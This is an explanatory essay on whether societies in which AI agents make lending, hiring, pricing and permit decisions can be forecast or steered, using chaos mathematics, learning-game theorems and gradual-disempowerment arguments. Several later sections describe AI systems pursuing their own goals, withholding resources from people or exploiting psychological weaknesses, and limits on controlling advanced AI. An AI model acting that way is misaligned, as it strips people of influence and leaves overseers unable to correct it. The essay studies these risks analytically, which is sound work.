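# Can societies in which AI systems make the decisions be predicted and steered over the long run?

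## What it means to predict or steer a society

Companies and governments are handing decisions about loans, jobs, prices and permits to artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree on whether anyone can predict the long-run path of such a society, and on whether anyone can change it. The long-run path is how a society's institutions, distribution of power and values change over decades or longer. The arguments draw on the study of complex systems, the mathematics of chaos and the record of social forecasting, where the same words often have different meanings.

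Suppose that in one city, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision) decide who gets a loan or a job interview, what rents and groceries cost, and which buildings get a permit. Each agent's input includes the others' output. After a bad quarter, the lending agent tightens credit in one district. Some shops there close, and the hiring agents rank the district's residents lower because more of them lack recent work. Rents fall. The permit agent gives priority to areas with rising demand, so the district's applications move down the queue. A year later, the lending agent's new data show weaker incomes and falling property values, which make its original decision look correct. Nobody designed the decline, and an auditor who examined any one agent might find nothing wrong with it.

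### Where AI systems already decide

Parts of this imaginary city already exist. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026), in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, surveyed 352 financial firms along with AI vendors and regulators. Of the firms, 52% were adopting AI agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots. For credit-risk modelling, 54% were at least piloting AI. A California lawsuit accuses the software company Workday of selling an AI tool that unlawfully screened out job applicants at other companies. Workday must face the claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), but they remain allegations.

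Governments are more cautious. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) reports that 27 of 36 member countries used AI in public services and 13 used it in policymaking. The figures cover 2023 and 2024 and exclude the United States and Germany. Governments mostly used generative AI for lower-risk work such as drafting and summarising. Similarly, *How Toronto is using Clariti's AI to speed up building permit approvals* (Nichols, 2026) describes software that helps prepare permit decisions, but doesn't make them, by flagging mistakes in initial applications.

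AI systems are moving, however, from preparing decisions to making them. In British finance in 2024, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's account of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). By September 2026, the OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government was describing a shift from systems that support officials' decisions to systems that act, in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026). An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture has called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (2026). More than half of federal agencies plan to pilot AI agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for switching them off, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City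 Hall* (2026).

### Complex systems, feedback and history

The imaginary city is hard to understand because of how its agents interact. Herbert Simon (1962) gave the classic description of such systems in *The Architecture of Complexity*. For Simon, a complex system has many parts that interact in no simple way, so someone who knows every part and every rule of interaction would still find it hard, though not necessarily impossible, to work out what the whole will do. He also argued that complex systems often take the form of hierarchies, with subsystems inside subsystems, and that analysts can use this structure to break them into more manageable pieces.

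A society of AI agents probably would not divide so neatly into separate parts. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used models from a single provider, OpenAI, so even competing banks may make the same mistake at the same time. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that a minor defect in a widely used general-purpose model can spread to every setting where firms have deployed it, so that failures which look separate share a cause.

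Much of the behaviour of a complex system comes from its feedback loops. In a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more change in the same direction. When depositors hear of withdrawals at a bank, for example, they withdraw their own money, which gives others a reason to follow. The district's decline worked the same way. Kolt and colleagues give a milder example from the housing market, where algorithms that predict house prices can influence what buyers pay, and those prices then feed into the next round of predictions. In a correcting loop, a change has effects that reverse it, as when high rents attract builders and the new flats bring rents down. Most societies contain both kinds of loop, and much of the argument about AI is about which kind it strengthens.

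An attractor is a state or pattern that many different starting points lead to. For example, towns that start with three local newspapers and towns that start with a dozen may all end up with one. Path dependence means that earlier events narrow later options. A country that built its railways to one gauge keeps buying trains to fit it, even if another gauge would be better. Attractors make history matter less, while path dependence makes it matter more. A society can show both if it has several attractors and early accidents determine which one it approaches.

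Lock-in occurs when a society reaches a state that is extremely hard to leave. The term applies whether the state is good or bad, and whether or not anyone chose it. For example, a constitution that no faction can overturn is a form of lock-in that many citizens would welcome.

### What a forecast can be about

A forecaster in the city could try to predict the exact course of events, including which shop closes, in which month, and who takes over the lease. A less ambitious forecaster could predict only statistical patterns, such as the share of loans that default in an ordinary year. A forecaster could also predict only the kind of state the city will end up in, such as having one dominant lender, without saying when or how it will get there.

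Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, point out that researchers can often derive the overall statistical relation between a stimulus and its responses but not the size of any single response. They also note that in a complex system a small difference in input may lead to a huge difference in outcome, and a large difference in input to nearly the same outcome. The latter happens around an attractor, so someone who cannot predict next month may still be right about where the system will settle. It is just as common to predict the near term well and miss the eventual outcome. Default rates, for example, can hold steady for years without helping a bank's managers foresee the run that closes it.

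So calling society "unpredictable" means little unless the speaker says which of these forecasts will fail and after how long.

### The prediction horizon

For the exact course of events, mathematics gives a definite answer to "how long". Some systems show sensitive dependence: tiny initial differences grow into large ones. In the standard case they grow exponentially, and the exponential rate at which two nearly identical starting states separate is the divergence rate, r. Mathematicians call it the (largest) Lyapunov exponent. If a forecaster's initial error has size *e*, then after a time *t* it has grown to about *e* multiplied by exp(*rt*). The forecast stops being useful when this product reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives

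T = (1/r) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

T is the prediction horizon. In *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the mathematician James Lighthill, who in 1986 apologised for misleading the educated public about how predictable Newton's laws make the world.

Better data extend the forecast horizon T only slowly, because T depends on the logarithm of the tolerated error divided by the initial error. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately adds only ln(10)/r, or about 2.3/r, to T, where r is the divergence rate. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a forecast of the city's rents double every month, so that r is about 0.69 per month. A planner whose data are off by 0.1% and who can tolerate an error of 10% can forecast 6.6 months ahead. With data ten times better, the planner can forecast 10 months ahead, and each further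 tenfold improvement adds another 3.3 months. Halving the divergence rate, by contrast, doubles the horizon. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues conclude in *Predictability* that the divergence rate basically determines the horizon, because the initial error and the tolerated error have so little effect.

The logistic map illustrates this limit. It takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself, multiplies the result by four, and repeats. The rule involves no chance, yet errors double on average at each step. Angelidis and colleagues show that, with the usual methods of computation, each extra decimal digit of precision adds only about 3.3 reliable steps. A computer that carries 16 digits loses the true sequence after roughly 53 steps, and one that carries 100 digits loses it after about 330. Beyond that point a forecaster can no longer say where the number is, but can still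 state the odds, because the statistical pattern is known exactly. From almost any starting number, the sequence spends a third of its time below one quarter and a third above three quarters.

The prediction horizon also depends on what the forecast is for. Xu and colleagues imagine farmers who need weather forecasts to be right 80% of the time. If forecasters can achieve that accuracy up to ten days ahead, research into monthly forecasts has no value for those farmers, though people who can accept less accuracy might still want it.

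The formula may not carry over to a society, because it assumes one dominant rate of error growth, whereas a city's prices change by the second and its institutions over decades. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* makes this point about turbulent fluids, where the horizon may be unrelated to the divergence rate. A slow part of a system can also remain predictable long after a fast part has become chaotic. In the model in *Strong Chaos without Butterfly Effect in Dynamical Systems with Feedback*, a regular component drives a chaotic one and is weakly influenced in return. Halving that influence makes the regular component's horizon about four times longer. Wild swings in automated pricing would therefore not by themselves show that a city's politics had become unpredictable. That would depend on how strongly prices affect politics.

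Another difficulty, peculiar to societies, is that forecasters are part of the system they are predicting, so their forecasts can change the outcome. People who read a forecast of a housing slump may sell and bring it on, or the city council may act to prevent it. Boffetta and colleagues assume an observer outside the system expressly to avoid the problem of a system that predicts itself.

### Steering without a forecast

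Steering means acting so that the long-run path moves reliably towards a chosen outcome, which is different from predicting that path. A thermostat steers a room's temperature by measuring it, comparing it with the setting and switching the heating on or off, without forecasting the weather. Astronomers can forecast an eclipse to the minute decades ahead but cannot prevent it.

The word "reliably" matters in that definition. In a system with sensitive dependence, almost anyone can change the course of events, since the smallest push eventually alters everything. But nobody can choose the result by a single push, so this kind of influence does not count as steering.

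Xu and colleagues separate prediction from steering less sharply. They describe research on complex systems as moving from explanation to prediction to intervention, and argue that an intervention will probably fail if it rests on a theory that predicts badly. This is partly right. The thermostat works only because its designer correctly predicted that heating warms a room, and in complex systems even the direction of an effect can be surprising. Their example is Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic across a whole network because drivers who each pick their quickest route crowd the same roads. A city that built such a road to reduce congestion would make it worse, and closing a road could help. But steering only requires predicting what a particular change made now would do in the short term, not where the city will be in fifty years.

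Correction after the fact also takes time, which matters little when heating a cold room but lets an epidemic spread. Kolt and colleagues compare the problem to border closures, which work best early, when officials know least, and may achieve little once the disease has spread. A society that steers by reacting needs to notice trouble and act on it before it grows too large to handle, and some kinds of harm can't be corrected afterwards at all.

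### When harm cannot be undone

Irreversible large-scale harm is damage to a whole society, or to humanity, that no later effort can repair. Not all large-scale harm is irreversible. For example, a financial crash can ruin millions of people and still leave the workers, laws and factories needed for a recovery.

Extinction is the clearest case, because nobody remains to repair anything. In an unrecoverable collapse, people survive but cannot rebuild the institutions, skills and supply chains that fed and governed them. Permanent loss of human influence is harder to see. The economy may keep running, and people may even live comfortably, but they can no longer change what their institutions do. This loss might come through a sudden seizure of control or through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces the people institutions used to depend on.

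A parable in Simon's paper helps distinguish a recoverable collapse from an unrecoverable one. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of a thousand parts each, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds in stable units of about ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus needs about four thousand times as long to finish a watch. Simon was explaining why evolution favours hierarchies, but the same reasoning applies to recovery. A society that can fall back on working towns, trades and records has far less to rebuild than one in which everything depends on everything else. A society is dependent on AI if stopping a system would harm its users more than they can bear because no working substitute remains. Such dependence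 would make the society more like one of Tempus's watches.

Except in the case of extinction, anyone who calls a collapse or a loss of influence "irreversible" is predicting the final kind of state, because they are claiming that no later generation will find a way out. Anyone who thinks the long-run path is unpredictable should be as hesitant to make that claim as to promise recovery.

### Four views

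People disagree about whether the long-run path of a society run by AI can be predicted and whether it can be steered. "Predicted" here means foreseeing the general direction or the kind of state the society ends up in, since hardly anyone claims to foresee the exact course of events over decades. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other, so four positions are possible.

| | **Nobody can steer the path** | **People can steer the path** |
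|---|---|---|
| **The path is unpredictable** | AI decision-makers that react to one another, some of them by learning rules that can turn chaotic, put society beyond both forecast and control. | Societies notice trouble as it arises and can correct their course without a long-range forecast. |
| **The path is predictable** | The direction is foreseeable, but competition stops anyone from changing it. | AI will let people foresee where their choices lead and choose a long-run future, perhaps even lock one in on purpose. |

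## The view that interacting AI decision-makers make society unpredictable and unsteerable

The most pessimistic of the four views holds that the imaginary city can't be predicted or steered over the long run. Its lending, hiring, pricing and permit agents keep reacting to one another, and each reaction changes the conditions that the others face. Better data would extend forecasts by only a few months. A new rule would set off further reactions that nobody could predict, so officials could change what happens in the city but couldn't choose the outcome. The case for this view draws on complexity theory, arguments about the limits of control and computation, and theorems about learning in games, though not everyone who makes these arguments accepts the conclusion.

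### Growth, feedback, cascades and rare extremes

Kolt and colleagues make the broadest version of the complexity argument. They find features of complex systems in AI models, in how companies train them, and in the settings where companies deploy them.

One of these marks is growth that outruns experience. The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year, on average, between 2010 and 2024. Developers can forecast a model's overall training error fairly well, because it falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power and data, but they cannot forecast which tasks the new model will be able to do. Kolt and colleagues compare the arrival of a new ability to water freezing at a certain temperature. Their example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The mathematician Terence Tao expected these to be beyond AI for at least several years, but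 OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25% of them, where earlier models had solved 2%. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A forecaster in the imaginary city would have to predict how agents interact while the agents' abilities were changing.

Feedback loops between AI models make prediction harder. A model's output can end up in the data from which developers train the next model, and errors may then compound from one generation to the next. For example, if a model that reads contracts is biased against consumers, later models that learn from its analyses may be more biased. Companies also use AI models to test the safety of other AI models, and Kolt and colleagues think the course of this loop is probably impossible to forecast in detail. People can't tell what effect a loop will have just from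 knowing that it exists. Kolt and colleagues note that training on AI-generated data has degraded some models, but that such data was central to building DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step.

Where systems depend on one another, a failure can cascade. A power cut can bring down internet connections, which can cause further power cuts. The size of such a cascade is hard to predict because a small change in how easily failures spread can change it greatly. Suppose that each failure causes *m* further failures on average. If *m* is below 1, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1 − *m*) failures in total, counting itself. That is 2 failures when *m* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *m* passes 1, the chain may continue until few systems are left to fail. An inspector who knows only that *m* lies between 0.8 and 1 cannot tell whether to expect 5 failures or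 hundreds.

Such a system can run for years between extreme events, so a good safety record is weak evidence that it is safe. Kolt and colleagues imagine an AI system that manages the water supply for the data centres that AI runs on. A single fault in that system could spread far beyond the water supply. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for defining systemic risk as harm that is actual or "reasonably foreseeable", because the worst cascades may be neither actual nor foreseeable until it is too late to stop them.

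All this explains why prediction is hard, but it does not show that steering is impossible. Kolt and colleagues recommend early and adaptable regulation, which would be pointless if nobody could steer society.

### Limits on control and on shortcuts

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Computer scientists usually check that a problem is solvable before spending years on it, but he finds no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that humans can safely control something more intelligent than themselves. Existing proposals either limit what a system can do, with tools such as confinement and off switches, or try to shape its goals. He considers the limits temporary measures at best. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he expects society to face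 it eventually. Several such systems would, in his view, be harder to make safe than one. He also rejects the idea of partial safety when humanity's survival is at stake.

This conclusion is narrower than it may seem. Yampolskiy grants that some kinds of control are probably possible in some situations, and that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable. The agents that set rents and rank job applicants fall somewhere between that program and a self-improving superintelligence. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, which a single counterexample would refute. Steering requires reliable rather than perfect control, so officials who usually manage to correct a lending agent are steering the city's credit even if they sometimes fail. The difference matters most where one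 failure would do irreversible harm, which is the case Yampolskiy has in mind.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, attributes the limit on prediction to computation itself. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to work through its steps. An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a century without following it day by day. Wolfram's favourite contrast is Rule 30, which determines the next colour of each cell in a row of black and white cells from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern so irregular that his company has used it to generate random numbers.

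Wolfram applies the idea to AI in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023). He argues that an AI system that makes full use of its computing power will perform irreducible computations, so its makers cannot foresee everything it does. Rules strict enough to prevent all surprises would also prevent much of what makes the system useful. He expects people to live among AI systems much as they live with nature, which they have never been able to predict fully.

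Wolfram supports irreducibility with many examples, but he has not proved that it holds for societies. He also stresses that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, where a shortcut exists. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, for example, but its pressure obeys a simple law. People could likewise predict the things they care about in an AI-run society, such as default rates or the distribution of power, if those things fall inside such a pocket.

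### A traffic game that stops settling

Game theorists have found a system, simple enough to work through by hand, that is chaotic in detail and regular on average. Every morning a large number of drivers choose between two roads. A share *x* of them takes road 1 and the rest take road 2. Each road gets slower in proportion to its traffic. The drivers, or the navigation agents that choose for them, learn by multiplicative weights, a standard rule in machine learning. After each trip they cut the probability of choosing each road by a factor that depends on how slow it was, then rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to one. The slower road loses out. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, show that the next day's share on road 1 is

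x' = x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − b)))

Here *b* is the balanced share, the share of traffic on road 1 at which both roads are equally slow. If *b* is 0.7, road 1 is the better road and carries 70% of the traffic at that point. Total travel time is also lowest there, so the split that suits each driver is also best for the city.

The number *a* measures how strongly the drivers as a group react to yesterday's traffic. It equals the volume of traffic multiplied by ln(1/(1 − ε)), where ε is the learning rate, so it rises when there are more drivers or they learn faster. With a learning rate of 1%, *a* is about 9 for 900 units of traffic and just over 10 for 1,000 units.

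That small increase is enough to destabilise traffic. If the share is a small distance *d* from balance, a day later the distance is about (1 − *ab*(1 − *b*)) × *d*. With *b* at 0.7 and *a* at 4, the factor is 0.16, so most of the gap closes in a day. With *a* at 8 it is −0.68, so the drivers overshoot to the other side, but by less each time. With *a* at 12 it is −1.52, and each overshoot is larger than the last. The balance is stable only while the factor is above −1, so *a* must be below 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)), or about 9.5. The drivers all have good reason to leave the slower road, but they leave it together and create a jam on the other one.

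Above 9.5 the traffic first settles into a two-day cycle. When *a* is 12, road 1 carries about 46% of the drivers one day and 94% the next. At about 12.9 this becomes a four-day cycle, and further doublings follow. Chotibut and colleagues prove that whenever *b* differs from 0.5, a strong enough reaction leads to chaos. They show that a three-day cycle exists, which by a classic theorem implies cycles of every length. The three-day cycle also implies Li–Yorke chaos, meaning that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and move apart again.

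The proof gives no formula for where chaos begins. When *b* = 0.7, solving the equation for a three-day cycle shows that one first appears at an *a* of about 17.9. Chaos starts at a smaller value of *a*, because any cycle whose length is not a power of two implies chaos, and a five-day cycle already exists when *a* is 16. The table follows two cities with *a* = 16 and *b* = 0.7 whose traffic differs by a tenth of a percentage point on the first day.

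| Day | Share on road 1, first city | Share on road 1, second city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| 15 | 47.7% | 51.8% |
| 20 | 71.9% | 51.0% |
| 22 | 80.0% | 26.6% |
| Average, days 0 to 21 | 69.6% | 70.3% |

If a planner mistook one city for the other, the forecast would be accurate to within five percentage points for 18 days but worthless by day 22.

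A system can be provably chaotic in the Li–Yorke sense and still be easy to forecast in practice. When *a* is 20, the theorem applies, but a city that starts at 50% soon settles into a repeating pattern of about 13%, almost 100% and 97%. Erratic starting points exist, but there may be so few of them that a city chosen at random would almost never have one.

### The average survives

The last row of the table shows what remains predictable. Both cities average close to 70%, the balanced share, although neither settles there. The reason becomes clear when the rule is written in terms of *y*, the logarithm of the odds x/(1 − x) that a driver takes road 1:

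y' = y − a(x − b)

Each day *y* falls by *a* times the amount by which road 1 was over its balanced share, or rises by *a* times the shortfall. Adding up these changes over *T* days and rearranging gives

average of x = b + (y at the start − y at the end) / (aT)

The average cannot drift away from *b*, because *y* would have to grow without limit, and *y* is bounded. It falls by at most *a*(1 − *b*) in a day when road 1 is too full, and rises by at most *ab* when road 1 is too empty. So once *y* is inside a certain band of width *a* around its balanced value, it never leaves. If a city starts inside the band, *y* ends at most *a* from where it started, which puts the average within 1/*T* of the balanced share. After 100 days the average is off by at most one percentage point, however erratic the daily traffic is. Chotibut and colleagues prove that the average converges to *b* for every *a*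 and every starting share other than 0 and 1.

This is what Wolfram calls a pocket of reducibility. Anyone who knows the two roads can state next year's average without simulating each day, even though nobody can say which road will be jammed on a given day.

The outcome can be bad even when the average is correct. Total travel time exceeds its minimum in proportion to the variance of the traffic. In the first city of the table, it is about 32% higher over the first 22 days than it would be at balance. When the two roads are identical and reactions are very strong, almost everyone switches road every day, and total travel time approaches twice the minimum. Drivers would not notice the problem from their long-run records, because both roads are equally slow on average.

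### Mixed crowds, imitation and larger games

Real drivers do not all learn at the same speed. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) allowed for different learning rates and starting habits, with as many as 999 types of driver in one simulation, and found that this diversity did not remove the chaos. Traffic settles if every type learns slowly, but becomes chaotic if the roads differ and every type learns fast enough. The average over all drivers and all days still converges to *b*, but the average for a single type need not match its value at balance, so a forecast that is right about the city's average traffic could still be wrong about any one group of commuters.

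Chaos can also arise under other learning rules. In *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) modelled people who compare their results with those of others, or with the alternative option, and switch if they could do better. The games had two options and rewarded people for doing what others were not doing. Chaos arose only when time moved in long enough steps, and it disappeared when people revised their choices continuously. Much of the chaos in these small games comes from large groups acting at the same time on outdated information.

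Larger games can be chaotic even when change is continuous. In replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, options that do better than average become more common. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) proved in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* that these dynamics can approximate almost any smoothly changing system to any desired precision, including the simplified weather model that made the "butterfly effect" famous.

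The most worrying result for the imaginary city, with its many agents and many options, may come from *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018). They drew the payoffs of complicated games at random and studied when the players' learning settles down. The range of conditions under which it does shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Because the payoffs are random, the result describes what to expect when nobody designs the rules. Payoffs in societies are not random, since laws, prices and contracts exist partly to make some patterns of behaviour stable.

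### Questions about the long run that no method can answer

Chaos makes forecasts fail when the starting point is measured imperfectly, but another barrier would remain even with perfect measurement. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether such a machine will ever stop. In *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved that players who follow replicator dynamics can simulate any Turing machine.

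The proof turns a computation into a game. The program and its input determine the players' starting mix of strategies. As the players learn, their mix tracks the computation, and it enters a particular region if and only if the program stops with a particular output. A general method for telling whether the mix ever enters a given region would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Andrade and colleagues conclude that, for some games, it is undecidable whether the mix will ever enter a given region and whether learning will ever approach an equilibrium.

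Many questions about the long-run path have this form, such as "Will one lender ever hold all of the city's loans?" If the city were a game of the kind in the proof, no method could answer such questions correctly for every starting point, even with complete knowledge of the rules and the present state. This impossibility depends on the word "ever". A forecaster with a perfect model and enough computing power could in principle find out whether one lender will hold all the loans within fifty years by simulating those years.

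The result is also about the worst case. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every starting point, but the question may still be answerable for a particular one, and may be easy for many. Andrade and colleagues point out that the result may not hold for a specific game or learning rule. For multiplicative weights in daily steps, as in the traffic game, they could simulate only machines whose running time has a known limit. Their game may need as many as 10^17 options, although they think the true number is far lower. The result also assumes exact starting values and no outside disturbance, conditions that no society meets. The theorem shows that simple learning rules do not guarantee that questions about the long run can be answered, but it gives no reason to think that any actual question about AI and society is undecidable.

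### When forgetting prevents chaos

In the traffic game so far, drivers never forget. A bad trip a year ago counts as much as one yesterday. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2022), in *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games*, added a forgetting rate σ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its weight that past experience loses each day. In terms of the log-odds, the rule becomes

y' = (1 − σ)y − a(x − b)

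Forgetting can replace chaos with a regular cycle. In simulations with *b* at 0.4, full memory led to chaos as reactions grew stronger. With σ, the rate of forgetting, at 0.25, chaos required much stronger reactions, and with σ at 0.5, nothing more complex than a two-day cycle appeared. For roads with *b* at 0.7, the theorem implies that under very strong reactions, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle once σ exceeds about 0.57. At that level of forgetting, drivers give yesterday's experience less than 43% of the weight they give today's, and a planner could forecast the resulting traffic indefinitely.

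But forgetting also makes the balance unstable at a lower value of *a*. With two identical roads, the balance is stable up to *a* = 8 when drivers have full memory, but only up to *a* = 4 when they remember only the last trip. The exact result about averages no longer holds either, because *y* now changes through forgetting as well as traffic, and the two effects don't add up to a simple total.

Forgetting makes the traffic easier to predict, but it can also make it harder to steer. With full memory, a planner can always restore stability by making the roads unequal enough, since the limit 2/(*b*(1 − *b*)) rises without bound as *b* approaches 0 or 1. Bielawski and colleagues prove that with any forgetting, there is a strength of reaction beyond which no choice of road capacities will make the balance stable.

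### From unpredictable to unsteerable

These theorems concern simple learners in games whose rules never change. The imaginary city's agents would face new laws, new competitors and new versions of one another. They might also do things the drivers in the game cannot, such as notice that everyone is overshooting and agree to take turns. Experiments can test more directly than these proofs whether groups of language models amplify small differences as the drivers do. There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond theory. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations of 20 mobile devices choosing among three wireless networks, in which multiplicative weights and a closely related algorithm failed to settle and did worse than a naive greedy rule.

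Even if the city did resemble the traffic game, a planner might still be able to steer it without forecasting traffic on any particular day. The mathematics used to prove the chaos also shows what a planner could change. In the first city of the table, halving the drivers' reaction from 16 to 8 would bring traffic from 50% to within one percentage point of balance in eight days. A planner could do that by making navigation agents learn more slowly or by reducing the number of cars. Letting agents update at different times, so that they do not all act on the same news at once, might also help. Widening road 1 would raise *b*, and the long-run average would rise with it even if daily traffic stayed chaotic.

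Slower learning alone can only help so much, though, because enough traffic will destabilise the roads at any fixed learning rate, however small. Chotibut and colleagues show that even when drivers slow their learning over time, which is the standard remedy, traffic growing with the square root of time is enough to keep the system chaotic, so a planner would have to keep adjusting.

Undecidability does not prevent steering either, because the theorem applies to a system that runs untouched, and steering involves intervening. Apart from its finite memory, an ordinary computer can run any program that a Turing machine can, and no general method can determine which programs would run forever. Its operator can still make every program stop by setting a time limit.

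The pessimist's better reply is that a predictable average does not prevent a single disaster. In the first city of the table, road 1 carries more than 95% of the traffic on six of the first 22 days. If that load would bring down a bridge, the bridge would fail before drivers saw the long-run average. Kolt and colleagues' cascades are dangerous for the same reason. An engineer who knew the typical range of the swings could still predict that the bridge would soon fail, though not on which day, and could close it or cap the traffic first. The danger is greatest when nobody has seen an extreme event before and the first one does permanent damage.

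To argue that an unpredictable society is also unsteerable, the pessimist needs a reason to think that no available change would work, or that nobody is in a position to make one. None of these theorems provides such a reason. In the traffic game, a single planner can slow every driver's reactions. But in the imaginary city, the lending agents belong to rival banks, and a bank that slowed its own agent might lose customers to those that did not.

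## The view that the direction is foreseeable but competition stops anyone changing it

Each of the rival banks in the imaginary city has a reason to make its lending agent quicker and cheaper to run. An observer can expect slow, costly checks to become rarer without knowing which bank will win. People who hold the second of the four views think society as a whole will drift this way, and that nobody will be able to stop it without losing out to competitors.

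In roulette, someone can foresee the drift without foreseeing the result of each spin. On a wheel with one zero, a gambler who bets on red wins 18 times in 37 on average, and so loses 2.7% of the money staked. After 100 bets of £1, the gambler still has better than a one-in-three chance of being ahead. After 10,000 bets, the chance is about one in 300. The expected loss has grown a hundredfold, to £270, while the typical swing due to luck has grown only tenfold, to £100. A weak pressure can outweigh much larger accidents if it acts in the same direction for long enough. The forecast would fail if the casino changed its rules halfway through.

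Hendrycks (2023) makes this kind of claim about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, arguing that people who know what competition will reward can predict some traits of future AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them. Similarly, people predicted eclipses without fully understanding gravity, and worked out the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA.

### Institutions that no longer need people

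The best-known version of this view is gradual disempowerment, which the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. They argue that institutions have served people because they needed them. A firm needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a newspaper needs readers. These people can strike, emigrate, refuse to fight or cancel a subscription, so those in charge had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content, whether or not they cared about their welfare. AI that does the same work for less removes the need for people, which weakens the pressure to serve them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling or seeking power.

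*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine whether AI systems that no longer need people would still provide for them. Humans and AI divide a stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a fifth of the stock to live as well as they did before AI. An AI system that cares nothing for people gains by leaving them that fifth only if their help accounts for more than a fifth of its full output. If it could reach 70% of its full output without them, both sides can gain from a deal. If it could reach 90%, no such deal exists, because people contribute 10% and need 20%. If the AI did not need people at all, they could still bargain for their fifth, but only if they could threaten to destroy more than a fifth of its output.

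The model treats AI as a party with its own goals. Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is the people who control it.

### Economy, culture and state

Most people get their share of what society produces mainly through wages. Mohseni cites economists who find that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces a worker. People would also lose their part in deciding what companies make and where they invest. In the imaginary city, lenders and shops would have no commercial reason to ask a district's residents what they want if those residents earned and spent very little.

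The argument about culture is that competition used to limit the spread of harmful ideas, because a society whose beliefs stopped people from working or staying alive fell behind its neighbours. AI labour removes that limit, so ideas that are bad for people could spread without making the society poorer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that rejects much of the theory, praises this point. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and might learn to exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

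A state that raised its revenue from AI companies and kept order with machines could survive a tax revolt, a general strike or a mutiny. Politicians would still pass the laws, but they might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a loop in which AI speeds up warfare until commanders can't follow it, which pushes them to hand more decisions to AI.

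Today, people who lose out in one of these areas can often use their influence in another to correct the problem. Voters can elect a government that taxes companies, and newspapers can expose a corrupt minister. But these corrections depend on people having money, information or votes that count. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how they could fail together. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all human work.) As people earn less, they can pay for fewer independent newspapers, think tanks and universities. With less scrutiny, politicians can more easily side with the companies that fund them, and those companies can then take over more of the economy and the media.

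*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that transfers of decisions to AI that are each reasonable on their own can together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions, even if elections and parliaments continue.

### Two banks and a 5% disadvantage

An example with invented numbers shows how competition could produce a result no competitor wants. Two banks, Ash and Birch, each make half of a city's loans, and both pay people to review their lending agents' decisions. Then Birch drops the review, so Ash's costs are now 5% higher than Birch's. Both banks add the same profit to each loan, so Ash's loans become more expensive than Birch's and borrowers move to Birch. The ratio of Ash's loans to Birch's falls by a fifth each year.

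The two banks together earn £20 million a year, which they split according to market share. But mistakes that nobody catches hurt local businesses, and so hurt both banks. This damage would cost each bank £1 million a year if no loans were reviewed, and £500,000 if half were.

| Years since Birch dropped review | Ash's share of loans | Ash's profit | Birch's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just before) | 50% | £10.0m | £10.0m |
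| 1 | 44% | £8.3m | £10.6m |
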